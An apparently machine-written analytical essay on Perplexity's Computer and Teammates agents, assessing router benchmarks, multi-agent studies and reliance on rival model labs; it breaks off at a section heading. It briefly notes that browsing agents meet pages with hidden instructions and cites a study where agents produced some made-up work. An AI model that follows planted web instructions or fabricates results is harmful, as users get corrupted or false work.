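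On 20 October Perplexity began letting users run the whole agent on a Mac, even without an internet connection. *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* (Voorhees, 2026) lists the available models as Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and PPLX Pro, a version of Qwen that Perplexity trained further. Computer asks permission before it sends anything to the cloud. Running locally uses fewer credits, but Perplexity recommends a Mac with at least 36 gigabytes of memory, which many people don't have. Perplexity had already introduced another local-first version, Portable Computer, in the summer.

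The October version runs code and tools in a sandbox on the Mac, so users no longer have to choose between isolating programs and keeping their data on their own machine. In February, Perplexity had treated the sandbox and the cloud as inseparable, but the sandbox provides most of the protection against faulty programs and works without the cloud. The cloud still has stronger models and can keep working when the laptop is closed.

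### Teammates and work that doesn't end

The coffee company's rivals will change their prices again next month, and the owner won't want to explain the project from the beginning each time. Dotson notes that Computer can remember past work and the user's style, using a memory system Perplexity calls Brain. According to TaxHeal's list from May, the accuracy of Computer's recall had risen from 77% to 95%, even though it was storing half as many memories. This would be a large improvement, but the list doesn't explain how anyone measured it, and some things are much easier to remember than others. Remembering that the owner likes bar charts, for example, is much easier than remembering which of eight rivals changed its delivery terms in March.

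In early November Perplexity built on this with Teammates, agents that take responsibility for ongoing work. The user gives each one a role, a standing brief and rules for when to involve a person. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*, a Teammate brings over projects, skills and memory from Computer. It has one lasting conversation with its owner, who doesn't have to start a new session for each job. Perplexity suggests roles such as running advertising campaigns, doing legal research and investigating software alerts. OpenAI and Anthropic had launched comparable agents a few weeks earlier. Srinivas expects organisations eventually to have hundreds of Teammates for every employee.

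A Teammate for the coffee company could watch the eight rivals, update the dashboard when a price changed and tell the sales team in Slack. For a larger goal, such as entering a new market, it would divide the work much as Computer does. It decides which parts can run at the same time and starts an agent with its own computer for each one. It then collects and checks the results, according to Sugue (2026) in *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*. Teammates on the same project share files and instructions and can message one another when something new turns up.

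Each Teammate has its own desktop and browser, so it can use websites for which Perplexity has no ready-made connection. This also exposes it to more pages that nobody has checked for hidden instructions. Perplexity encrypts saved passwords and keeps each Teammate on an isolated computer, and users can take over the controls. But a person with hundreds of Teammates won't be watching most of them, so safety depends heavily on the rules for when a Teammate must ask the user.

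A new Teammate uses Claude Opus 5.5 by default, and any agents it starts use the same model unless the user says otherwise, Sugue reports. If the coffee company kept the default settings, a single Anthropic model would plan the research, carry it out and check the results. That default is surprising because nine months earlier, in February, Perplexity had argued that a full workflow needed access to all the frontier models.

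Teammates is still a research preview, open only to individual Max subscribers on the web, and Perplexity may change the default. Perplexity may have chosen a single model to make the agents' work more consistent, or because Opus 5.5 was good enough at everything that switching wasn't worth the trouble. Users can still ask for different models for different tasks, but they have to decide when a different model would be better, which Computer was supposed to do for them.

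## Whether models are specialising or becoming interchangeable

Srinivas's argument depends on models specialising. Models are specialised if different models are best at different tasks, by a margin that users would notice, and they are specialising if those margins are also growing. If Claude writes the coffee company's best code and GPT is best at sorting its reviews, the models are specialised, but only a comparison over time can show whether the margins are growing.

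If the gaps in performance between models are shrinking, models are commoditising and buyers are left to choose on price. Perplexity's executives presented specialisation and commoditisation as the two alternatives, but one model could also lead at nearly everything. It might be better at code than at prose, but if no other model writes better prose, a customer can use it for both. An orchestrator choosing the best model for each part of a job would then keep picking the same one.

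### What Perplexity's customers used

Perplexity's main evidence came from its business customers. Its executives told VentureBeat that two models handled more than 90% of enterprise tasks in January 2025, but that by December no model handled more than 25%, which means at least four were sharing the work. About 21 new frontier models appeared in 2025, one every 17.5 days on average.

The shift is large, but commoditisation could have produced it too. If four models each do a quarter of the work, they may be specialising, as Perplexity believes, with Claude writing nearly all the code and Gemini nearly all the advertisements. Or each may be doing a quarter of every kind of task because customers can't tell them apart. The totals would be the same either way, so only the shares for each kind of task would show which is happening. VentureBeat wrote that no model passed 25% "across businesses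 and task types". If that means no model passed 25% within any one type, it counts against specialisation, since a specialist ought to dominate its speciality.

Perplexity also made some of these choices itself. The executives attributed the shift partly to improvements in Perplexity's routing, and a later VentureBeat article described the figures as queries "routing to" two models. If Perplexity's engineers believe that models are specialising and build a router based on that belief, usage will spread across models whether or not they are right.

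The number of models customers could choose from also grew. If customers picked at random, each model would get half the usage with two available and a tenth with ten. The 25% limit also applies to individual models, so a lab with three popular models could still have had most of the usage.

These customers had also chosen Perplexity, which has long let subscribers switch between models. People who are happy with Claude alone are more likely to buy it from Anthropic. Usage does not measure quality either, because people often use whichever model is the default, the fastest or the newest.

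Srinivas's claim that over half of business users select several models in a working day avoids the routing problem, because the users choose the models themselves. Someone who codes with Claude and then opens Gemini to write a letter presumably has a reason for switching. But the figure also includes anyone who disliked Claude's answer and tried the same question on Gemini, or who wanted to try a newly released model.

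There is some support from outside Perplexity in a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, which found that 81% of enterprises were using three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Because this counts families, a new version of Claude doesn't add to the total. The survey also broke down use by task, which Perplexity's figures don't, and found that Gemini was strong in most kinds of work but had a much smaller share of coding. These findings are decent evidence that buyers see differences between models, but a16z invests in AI companies, and its 81% includes firms that were only testing some of the models.

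After Computer's launch, Perplexity wrote in a blog post, quoted by CIO Dive, that orchestrating across models and model families was "the only way" to build a system versatile enough for real work. Showing this would require a comparison of how well the models do the work, which usage data cannot provide.

### How much the right choice is worth

The most that routing can gain is the average, over tasks, of the best model's score on each task, minus the average score of the best single model. If *s*(*m*, *t*) is the score of model *m* on task *t*, then:

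gain = mean over *t* of [ max over *m* of *s*(*m*, *t*) ] − max over *m* of [ mean over *t* of *s*(*m*, *t*) ]

The first half picks the best model for each task and then averages the winning scores, while the second averages each model's scores across tasks and then picks the best model. Here are some invented scores for two models on three equally common types of task.

| Task type | Model A | Model B | Better of the two |
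|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| Prose | 70 | 88 | 88 |
| Arithmetic | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 80 | 81 | 86 |

A company that used B for everything would average 81, and one with perfect routing would average 86. A router that picks the better model 80% of the time averages 83.8, losing nearly half of that 5-point gain. Choosing at random averages 80.5, which is worse than using B for everything. In this example, a router has to be right about 55% of the time to match B alone.

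If A and B both scored 81 on everything, they would be interchangeable and the gain would be zero. The gain would also be zero if a new model, C, scored 92, 90 and 85, because nobody would need to choose between A and B, even though they would be as specialised as before.

The formula compares many models with one, but Perplexity competes with labs that each have several. Suppose B's maker also sells a coding model that scores 86. A customer who buys only from that maker can average 84.7, and adding A raises that average by only 1.3 points. So even a large gain from routing doesn't show that a customer needs models from several companies.

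### What routers gain in tests

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these gains on real models, testing ten routing methods on 33 models and 21 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, code and general knowledge. In one part of the study, five routers chose among 20 small models of similar size. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a later paper on how to judge routers, reports that the best single model averaged 68.0, while using the best model for each set of questions averaged 73.1. That gain of 5.1 points is close to the one in the invented example. The best router averaged 71.9, achieving about three-quarters of that gain, but another averaged only 61.3, worse than sending every question to the best single model.

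Those models were far smaller than the ones Computer uses. The other part of the study tested 13 flagship models, of which GPT-5 had the best average score. The best routers beat it by up to 4%, or matched it for up to 31.7% less money. The savings were possible because much cheaper models equalled the leading ones on some mathematics and question-answering tests. Several routers did not beat GPT-5. The automatic router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many labs' models, scored 24.7% lower, though it chose from a different set of models.

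Perplexity advertises the number of models in Computer, but that number may not matter much. Li and colleagues found that most of the possible gain came from expanding a very small pool to a moderate one, and that a few well-chosen models could do better than a larger group picked at random.

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison that looked more closely at commercial routers, sent 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories to 12 routers. Most did about as well as the strongest model available to them, at about the same cost, because they chose it too often. Two saved roughly 35% while losing less than 2% in accuracy. Many routers were also fragile, often switching models when the researchers reworded a question or added a typing error.

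GPT-5, which contains its own router, was the most accurate at every level of difficulty, although it could choose only among OpenAI's models. Microsoft's Azure router, which at the time also offered only OpenAI models, came first in the overall ranking. Not Diamond, a commercial router with 26 models in the test, came last because it often picked expensive ones. The ranking shows that a router limited to one lab's models can beat one with a wider choice, but it rewards low cost and speed as well as accuracy, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models were enough for every job.

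The models in both studies are now old. Lee (2026) tested 14 newer ones for *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They answered 98 questions in each of English, Korean and Hindi, 294 in total. The questions covered seven task types, such as coding, mathematics and calling software tools. Lee ran the test twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times.

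Opus 5 did best, with 245 correct answers. Giving each type of task to the model that was best at it raised the total to 266, and choosing the best model for every question would have raised it to 274. The table compares these results, as percentages, with those for the small models.

| Test | Best single model | Best model for each type of task | Gain | Best model for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
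| Li and colleagues, 20 small models | 68.0 | 73.1 | 5.1 | 91.6 |
| Lee, 14 recent models | 83.3 | 90.5 | 7.1 | 93.2 |

For Li and colleagues, a "type of task" is one set of questions.

This is the best support for specialisation among these studies. Seven of the 14 models had nearly interchangeable overall scores, finishing within nine questions of each other, but they were good at different types of task. Sharing out the work would have recovered 21 of the 49 questions that Opus 5 missed.

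The 7.1-point gain is probably too high, though, because Lee picked the winner for each type of task using the same questions that produced the score. With 14 models and 42 questions of each type, some winners were probably lucky. Luck also affects the ranking, since 5.37% of the individual scores changed when Lee repeated the test with the same settings. Five different models took first place under different reasonable ways of scoring or within a single language.

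The savings were more impressive. A fixed table that also accounted for price got 262 answers right for $3.33, while Opus 5 got 245 right for $7.69. The cost difference is far larger than the variation between the two runs.

Lee's results also cast doubt on the value of Perplexity's private routing rule. Once each type of task had its own model, a better router could have added only eight correct answers, seven of them on coding problems. If the same holds for the work people give to Computer, a competitor could get most of the benefit from a short table assigning a model to each type of task, like the one Perplexity described to reporters at launch.

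### The ideal router

More optimistically, *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that choosing the best model for every question could result in 54% fewer errors than the best single model makes, or cost 85% less at the same quality. Lee's figures imply a similar reduction in errors, since a perfect choice would cut wrong answers from 49 to 20, or by 59%.

But nobody has a router like that. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that many reached similar accuracy, far below the ideal. More training data and larger models for reading the questions added only 1.24 points on average. The routers learned which kinds of question each model was generally good at, but couldn't predict which model would succeed on a particular hard question.

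Luck also raises the ideal. If 20 models guessed independently at a question with four possible answers, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, and a simple calculation of the ideal would include those lucky guesses as answers a router could have picked. *The Capability Frontier* corrects its estimate for bias, and Lee's second run removes some lucky answers, which may be one reason the last column of the table is so much further ahead for the small models.

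*The Routing Plateau* suggests letting a model start on a task before deciding whether it is the right one. An agent like Computer is well suited to this because it has the results of each part before it finishes the job. It could have one model write the coffee company's page, test the page, and hand it to another model if it didn't work. This would cost more than choosing correctly at the start, but the orchestrator wouldn't have to predict which model would succeed.

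All of these tests use short tasks with answers that a program or another model can mark. They leave out pictures and video, where models differ most obviously. They also don't test whether a whole job turns out better when several models share it.

### When models are wrong together

Routing between models helps only if they fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so more often if they were individually accurate, and also if they came from the same developer.

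The finding about accuracy weakens Srinivas's argument because it suggests that models become more alike as they improve. But the finding about developers supports it, because a customer who wants a second opinion on Claude's work should learn more from GPT than from another Claude model.

In an October 2026 test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, because weaker models that made the same mistakes outvoted it.

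But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a router that always picked a correct model when there was one would have beaten the best single model by almost 8 points, even though voting made results worse. Models that often give the same wrong answer can still fail on somewhat different questions. To benefit from those differences, someone has to identify which model is right on each question, and a lawyer who needs to ask the question probably can't.

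Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. Some shared error is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this is also true of people, whose errors are much less alike. Agreement among three models in Perplexity's Model Council is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among three people.

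### One general ability

Models that score well in coding also tend to score well in mathematics, which suggests that they are not highly specialised. The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. Because the rankings agree this much, Epoch AI can combine 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability.

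Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences in a set of scores. The first accounts for about half of the variation, and models that have more of it do better on every benchmark. The second accounts for much less. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

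Two other studies have found an even stronger general factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation across twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It used scores from the same leaderboard, so the two results aren't independent.

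These figures make models look more interchangeable than they are to someone choosing between the best ones. Leaderboards include older and newer models, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. Newer models tend to be better at most tasks, just as older children tend to be better at both reading and arithmetic. Models released around the same time can still have different strengths, as children in the same class do.

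Zhu tried to correct for this by removing the effect of release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. This lowered the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to about 60%. Several factors together also predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark slightly better than one factor did, though only with the simpler prediction methods. So the scores reflect a little besides general ability.

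A little specialisation may be enough for Perplexity, because its orchestrator chooses among the current leading models. These have similar general ability, so their remaining differences determine which one does a given task better. Lee's results are consistent with this, since seven models performed almost equally overall but the best one varied by type of task.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one deep ability, so improving it makes a model better at everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and models improve at all of them because labs pay for the training that customers want. Claudiness is modest evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

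Neither explanation gives Perplexity reason to expect that models will stay specialised. If performance on most tasks depends on one underlying ability, the lab that is furthest ahead should lead at nearly everything. If the abilities are separate, models differ because of how labs spend their money, which labs can change. Anthropic could spend more on improving its models' mathematics, for example, and OpenAI on improving its models' prose. Models would stay specialised only as long as they had different weaknesses, and the largest labs are trying to make models that are good at everything.

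### The February roles by December

Perplexity assigned Computer's original roles to models that have since been overtaken. By December the leading labs were selling Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The router studies above predate these models, and Lee's test, the most recent, covers only their predecessors. It is easier to check what Perplexity did with the roles.

Perplexity gave several roles, including planning and images, to different models within about three months, so its February list of assignments was out of date by summer. The roles themselves remained because the work still required planning and images.

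This pattern suggests close competition more than growing specialisation. If models were specialising, Anthropic's lead in planning should have become harder to overturn, but Perplexity moved the job to OpenAI and then partly back to Anthropic. Price may have influenced those decisions, so they may not reflect quality alone. Still, they are stronger evidence for Shevelenko's argument for being able to switch models than for the claim that each model has its own speciality.

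Roles that depend on speed or price, such as Grok's, may last longer, because some work will never need the most expensive model. But a lab that sells an expensive model can often fill these roles too, with a cheaper model of its own. In the price list that Lee used, OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens (word fragments) for its top GPT-5.6 model, 25 times the $1.20 it charged for the smallest.

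Perplexity's Teammates, which use Opus 5.5 as the default throughout, come closest to having one model do everything. Opus 5.5 may not be the best model for every task, though. Its predecessor, Opus 5, came first in Lee's test but missed 21 questions that a table assigning one model to each type of task would have got right. Most users would never notice those misses, so they wouldn't pay someone to choose models for them.

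## Whether combining models produces better work

An orchestrator could choose the best model for each part of a job and still produce a bad result. The coffee company's dashboard needs comparable prices, charts that match the prices and a summary that matches the charts. Each time one model passes work to another, it has to put the relevant information into a message or a file, and it may leave something out. The routing tests didn't measure how these handovers affected the quality of the work.

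### Three possible causes

If Computer makes a better dashboard than an ordinary chatbot does, at least three things could explain it. Computer may have a better harness, or it may gain from running several agents at once or from using models from different makers. Only the last is a reason to prefer an independent company. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
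|---|---|---|
| A better harness | The software around the model | The model and the budget |
| More agents | One agent or several | The model, the tools and the total budget |
| Models from different makers | One maker's models throughout, or a mixture | The harness, the number of agents and the budget |

The budget matters because several agents usually use more tokens than one, and a single agent might also do better with that many. In the last comparison, as with routing, the mixture has to beat the best single model, not just the average.

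### What Perplexity measured

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) presents Perplexity's data on Computer. The paper's two contacts are Jeremy Yang of Harvard Business School and Jerry Ma of Perplexity. Perplexity announced the study as an analysis of its own usage in collaboration with Harvard, so the company had a stake in the results.

The study covers Computer's first three months, from 27 February to 27 May. By the end, the cumulative number of queries was 84 times the first week's total. Without any growth in usage, it would have been about 13 times. An average week after the first had about seven times as many queries as the first week. Some of that growth presumably came from wider access, because only Max subscribers could use Computer at launch.

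A language model sorted 100,000 of the queries by type. Research and analysis made up 25.8%, and creating documents and other assets 18.6%. The most common subjects were software (13.8%) and finance (10.8%). In a smaller sample, 51% of Computer queries required expertise in three or more fields, compared with 17% of the same users' queries to Search, Perplexity's answer engine. This supports Srinivas's premise that whole jobs need several strengths, but it doesn't show that they need several models, since one model can know about design, mathematics and accounting.

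The researchers compared the two products using 10,000 cases in which the same person gave both almost exactly the same opening request. They kept only Computer sessions that went beyond research, for example by running code or writing a file. Computer worked for 26 minutes on average and Search for 33 seconds. They estimate that a person would need 269 minutes to finish the job with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, a saving of 87% in time and 94% in cost.

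However, the researchers estimated how long people would take rather than timing them. They assigned a human time to each of Computer's actions, such as 5 minutes for running a command, 10 for editing a file and 15 for writing one. They then allowed 10 minutes for a person to instruct Computer and check its work. If Computer edits a file six times because it keeps getting it wrong, the estimate for the person goes up by an hour, and Computer appears to have saved more time.

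A language model that saw only the requests estimated a similar average, 227 minutes. Computer would still be cheaper on average even if the human times were 16 times too high. Yang describes the figures as "approximate orders of magnitude" in a shorter account, also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*.

### When delegation pays

The study also contains a simple model of when an agent is worth using. A task has *s* steps, each a small piece of work such as a lookup or a calculation. Its total cost is *f* + *ms*, where *f* is the fixed cost of starting the task and *m* is the cost of each step. An agent has a higher fixed cost because the user has to explain the whole job and check the result. It costs less per step because the user doesn't have to carry out the steps. The two methods cost the same when:

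*s* = (*f* for the agent − *f* for Search) / (*m* for Search − *m* for the agent)

In the study's example, which uses invented numbers, the break-even point is 1.06 steps, so the agent is cheaper for any task longer than a single step. The study's measured costs allow a more realistic estimate. Each step cost $0.16 with Computer and $2.05 for a person using Search. At $46 an hour, the study's wage for business work, ten minutes of instructing and checking Computer costs $7.67. If typing a question into Search takes one minute, that costs $0.77. Dividing the $6.90 difference by the $1.89 saved per step gives a break-even point of about 3.7 steps, so Computer is cheaper for tasks of four or more steps.

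| Steps | Person using Search | Person using Computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.82 | $7.83 |
| 4 | $8.97 | $8.31 |
| 20 | $41.77 | $10.87 |
| 100 | $205.77 | $23.67 |

The break-even point depends heavily on how long the checking takes. If the coffee company's owner spends an hour on it, the fixed cost rises to $46 and Computer is cheaper only from the 24th step. Checking a dashboard that covers the prices, delivery terms and reviews of eight rivals could reasonably take an hour. The researchers found that Computer remained cheaper on average with checking times of up to 260 minutes, because the jobs in their sample were long.

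The model also counts every finished task as a success. If the owner had to throw away half the dashboards and start again, each usable one would cost twice as much on average. With ten minutes of checking, the break-even point would rise from 3.7 steps to about 8.4. The agent would still have the advantage on long jobs, but more can go wrong in them.

### Satisfied users and good work

In its matched comparison, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* judges quality by what users did next, such as correcting an answer or asking again, rather than by grading the finished work. By this measure, 1.3% of Computer's responses caused medium or high dissatisfaction, compared with 2.9% of Search's. With mild dissatisfaction included, the figures were 10.8% and 16.6%.

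The measure counts users as dissatisfied when they complain about a mistake, such as a wrong price, so those who don't notice the mistake count as satisfied. It also leaves out anyone who gives up after the first answer, because it covers only sessions with more than one turn. Users may be worse at spotting Computer's mistakes than Search's, because more of their Computer queries fall outside their main occupation. A coffee seller who can recognize a wrong price may not notice a fault in code, for example. In another part of the study, 59% of users' Computer queries fell outside their main occupation, compared with 50% of their Search queries.

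The study found that users stopped Computer in 3.7% of sessions and Search in 3.4%, and presents the similar rates as a sign of trust. But Computer's main attraction is that users can leave it to work alone, and they can't stop it while they are away. The pairing may also have favoured Computer. People often try a second product because the first one disappointed them, so the sample could contain many requests that Search handled badly.

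The earlier study *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) shows that speed and low cost are poor guides to quality. It compared agents with people on 16 long, realistic tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents, much like Computer, were 88.3% to 96.6% faster and 90.4% to 96.2% cheaper, but their work was worse, and some of it was made up. Handing work to AI also slowed people down by 17.7%, largely because they had to check and debug its results. Those agents are more than a year old, and today's make fewer mistakes.

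Even a perfect measure of quality would not have shown why Computer did better than Search, because the two products differ in their harness, number of agents and choice of models. Yang calls Search a "conservative baseline", since earlier research had found that chatbots save time compared with working without them. Search is a reasonable baseline for measuring the value of agents in general, but measuring what Computer adds beyond other agents would have required comparing it with one, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

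### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested the effect of adding agents much more directly. The researchers, from Google and MIT, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and computing budget, and tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure. In one structure, an orchestrator directed sub-agents, as in Perplexity's Computer.

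| Task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read a company's official filings while another read the news and a third looked at the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. The success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

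Tasks in Minecraft, a building game, required steps in a fixed order. Making a stone wall needed only three steps. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third made the wall. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

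The coffee company's research looks most like the financial tasks, because an agent studying one rival doesn't need to wait for an agent studying another. Writing the page is closer to fixing software, where a single agent did slightly better. An orchestrator should therefore split up the research and leave the page to one agent. However, an orchestrator barely helped with web research in these tests, and research is the most common use of Computer. Agents that debated with one another without an orchestrator did 9.2% better than a single agent on those tasks.

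Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding. It is a problem for companies that sell orchestration, because better models will pass that threshold on more and more tasks. The study tested models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models would complete more of the tasks alone. But people also give better models harder jobs, so there may always be some work below the threshold.

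With an orchestrator, the teams also achieved only about a third as many successes per token. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit in web development. Each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight agents, but more as it grew beyond that. The customer pays for the extra messages in a larger team, though the team may still be worthwhile if it finishes sooner.

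### How mistakes spread

A single agent has the whole history of a job in one place, at least until its context window fills up. A sub-agent usually sends back only a summary. If it finds that a rival's price excludes delivery but reports only the price, the orchestrator receives no sign that anything is missing. It passes the figure to the agent drawing the chart, and the rival looks cheaper to the owner than it is.

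Checking agents' work before combining it reduces the extra work that coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues estimated this extra work from the agents' records. Their estimate was 17.2 times the single-agent level when agents worked separately and the system just joined their results, but 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked the results first. The teams' final failure rates, however, were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

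An orchestrator can keep track of facts better than a single agent. Agents working alone lost information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. However, an orchestrator can correct only the mistakes it detects. It might flag a bag of coffee priced at a tenth of the others, but would probably miss a plausible price from last year.

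It is less clear which role most needs a strong model. In a web-research test by Kim and colleagues, strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak sub-agents under a strong one. This held for all three labs' models. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) found a different weak point in a team of agents that operated Android phones. Using a small model for the role called the Cortex, and leaving the other roles unchanged, cut the success rate from about 79% to 10%. A company that uses cheap models to save money therefore has to test each role, because one poor choice can make the whole system fail at most of its tasks.

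### Mixing makers

Combining models is clearly useful when one model can't do part of a job, such as making a video. It is harder to tell whether Claude and GPT do better together on work that either could do alone.

Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research, combining models from the same lab and from different labs. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used the stronger model throughout. Teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. These results are evidence against mixing models carelessly, but they don't settle whether Perplexity's approach works, because many of the teams combined strong models with weaker ones. Adding a weak worker can make a team's results worse even if two equally strong models from rival companies would work well together.

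*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) combined two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixture generally did no better than the best single-model workflow. Software had designed the mixture automatically, and the researchers still expected a carefully designed one to be useful, for instance by giving simple tasks to a small model and difficult tasks to a stronger one.

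Results from debates between models are more favourable. *PACE* (2026) re-examined an experiment that mixed GPT-4o mini with Meta's Llama 3.1. The mixture beat the average of the two models used alone under all four debate methods. It also beat the better model under three of them, which is what matters to a customer. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixed groups beat the best single model on a test of formal logic, even when both used the same number of agents.

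These gains came from several models working on the same question, which resembles Perplexity's Model Council more than Computer's usual method. A logic question also has one correct answer, while the coffee company needs several kinds of work to fit together.

There is better evidence that combining different companies' models saves money. In *Delegent* (2026), Claude Code delegated parts of its work to a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Coding tasks cost 38% to 57% as much as with the frontier model alone, including the small model's fees. The pair sometimes solved more tasks, but the paper claims only that performance didn't suffer. Short coding tasks took about twice as long, which matters much less when an agent is left to work overnight than when someone is waiting for the result.

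*Delegent* supports Srinivas's later argument about cost, because its system combined a model from Anthropic with one from Alibaba. But the system ran on Anthropic's agent with a fairly small amount of extra software, so a customer with a good programmer could do the same without Perplexity.

### What reviewers noticed

Perplexity cancelled a press demonstration of Computer because of bugs. This was embarrassing, since Computer was supposed to work unattended, but new software often has bugs, whether it uses one model or 19. The people who tried it afterwards liked a lot about it.

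In *Perplexity Computer*, Zieminski describes staying up for a night to test the product and ending up with two small apps, four finished research packets and an automated task. She admits to having gushed about Perplexity before, so she was a sympathetic tester, but she did get finished work from one night. Much of it was research, which divides well among agents.

In *I Gave Perplexity Computer My To-Do List for a Week*, Mejba Ahmed calls Computer the "most capable agent orchestrator" he had tested but also the "least communicative". It could run several lines of research at once and build an interactive dashboard, but it could also misread an ambiguous request and spend hundreds of credits on the wrong task.

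Perplexity's data are consistent with that complaint. Computer asked an open clarifying question in 16.9% of the matched sessions and went ahead with its own interpretation in most of the rest. Many of those requests were probably clear enough. For the others, answering a question first, such as whether prices should include delivery, would have been far less trouble for the user than getting a dashboard with the wrong prices.

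The programmer David Ondrej praised Computer's ease of use and web browsing but found its connection to GitHub limited, according to Geeky Gadgets. The strengths and weaknesses these reviewers noticed come mostly from the harness, so they aren't evidence for or against mixing models.

Price can also distort a comparison. A reader of the newsletter aiblewmymind objected to a test in which Computer had done well against other agents, saying that good results from a $200 plan were "only to be expected", and wanted ChatGPT's $200 plan tested too. The results of that comparison would still depend on the two products' harnesses as well as their models.

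Computer allows a cleaner test, because users can choose the model for each part of a job. A reviewer could give it 50 jobs with automatic routing, repeat them with Claude Opus in every role it can fill, and ask people to grade the results without knowing which setup produced them. Perplexity could do this with thousands of jobs and publish the costs as well.

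## Dependence on suppliers that are also competitors

Even a clear win for mixed models would help Perplexity only while the makers of those models kept selling to it. Most of them now have an agent of their own to sell to the same customers. The objection to Perplexity's position goes like this:

1. Computer needs the best models to do its best work.
2. The labs that make those models sell agents that compete with Computer.
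3. Each lab decides who may buy its models, when, at what price and with which features.
4. A lab will use that power against Perplexity if it gains more than it loses by doing so.

Therefore Perplexity's competitors can make its product worse whenever it suits them.

The third premise describes how labs ordinarily sell models, within the limits of their contracts. The first premise is weaker than it looks, because for many kinds of work the second-best model is nearly as good as the best, so losing one of them does little harm. The objection depends mostly on the fourth premise.

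### What the suppliers sell

Perplexity had been early with cited search, but its suppliers were already selling agents when it launched Computer. Anthropic had Claude Cowork for office work and Claude Code for programmers, OpenAI had Codex, and Google had its Gemini assistant and Antigravity. VentureBeat repeated The Verge's description of Computer as "somewhere between OpenClaw and Claude Cowork".

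The labs' products came even closer to Perplexity's in the autumn. According to Kanchwala, OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called Dots, on 29 September, and Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Each Dot runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and browser, and can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. Duet gives professionals and small-business owners a daily briefing and does jobs that range from scheduling to building web apps. Perplexity's Teammates followed in early November. Asplund found that the labs usually have to catch up with Perplexity's early products, but this time OpenAI and Anthropic launched first.

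Duet still has obvious limitations. It is open only to American subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans, through a waiting list, though few people can use Teammates yet either. Duet checks connected accounts every few hours instead of continuously, so if a supplier emailed the coffee company at nine to cancel that day's delivery, Duet might not mention it until lunchtime. Anthropic has also warned that Duet can misjudge what is urgent.

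Teammates run on Claude by default, so Anthropic earns money whether a coffee company chooses a Teammate or Duet. Anthropic was willing to supply the model for a direct competitor to an agent it had opened only about two weeks before, which supports Srinivas's position. But a decision by Anthropic could also affect every Teammate whose owner had kept the default.

### How a lab could make Computer worse

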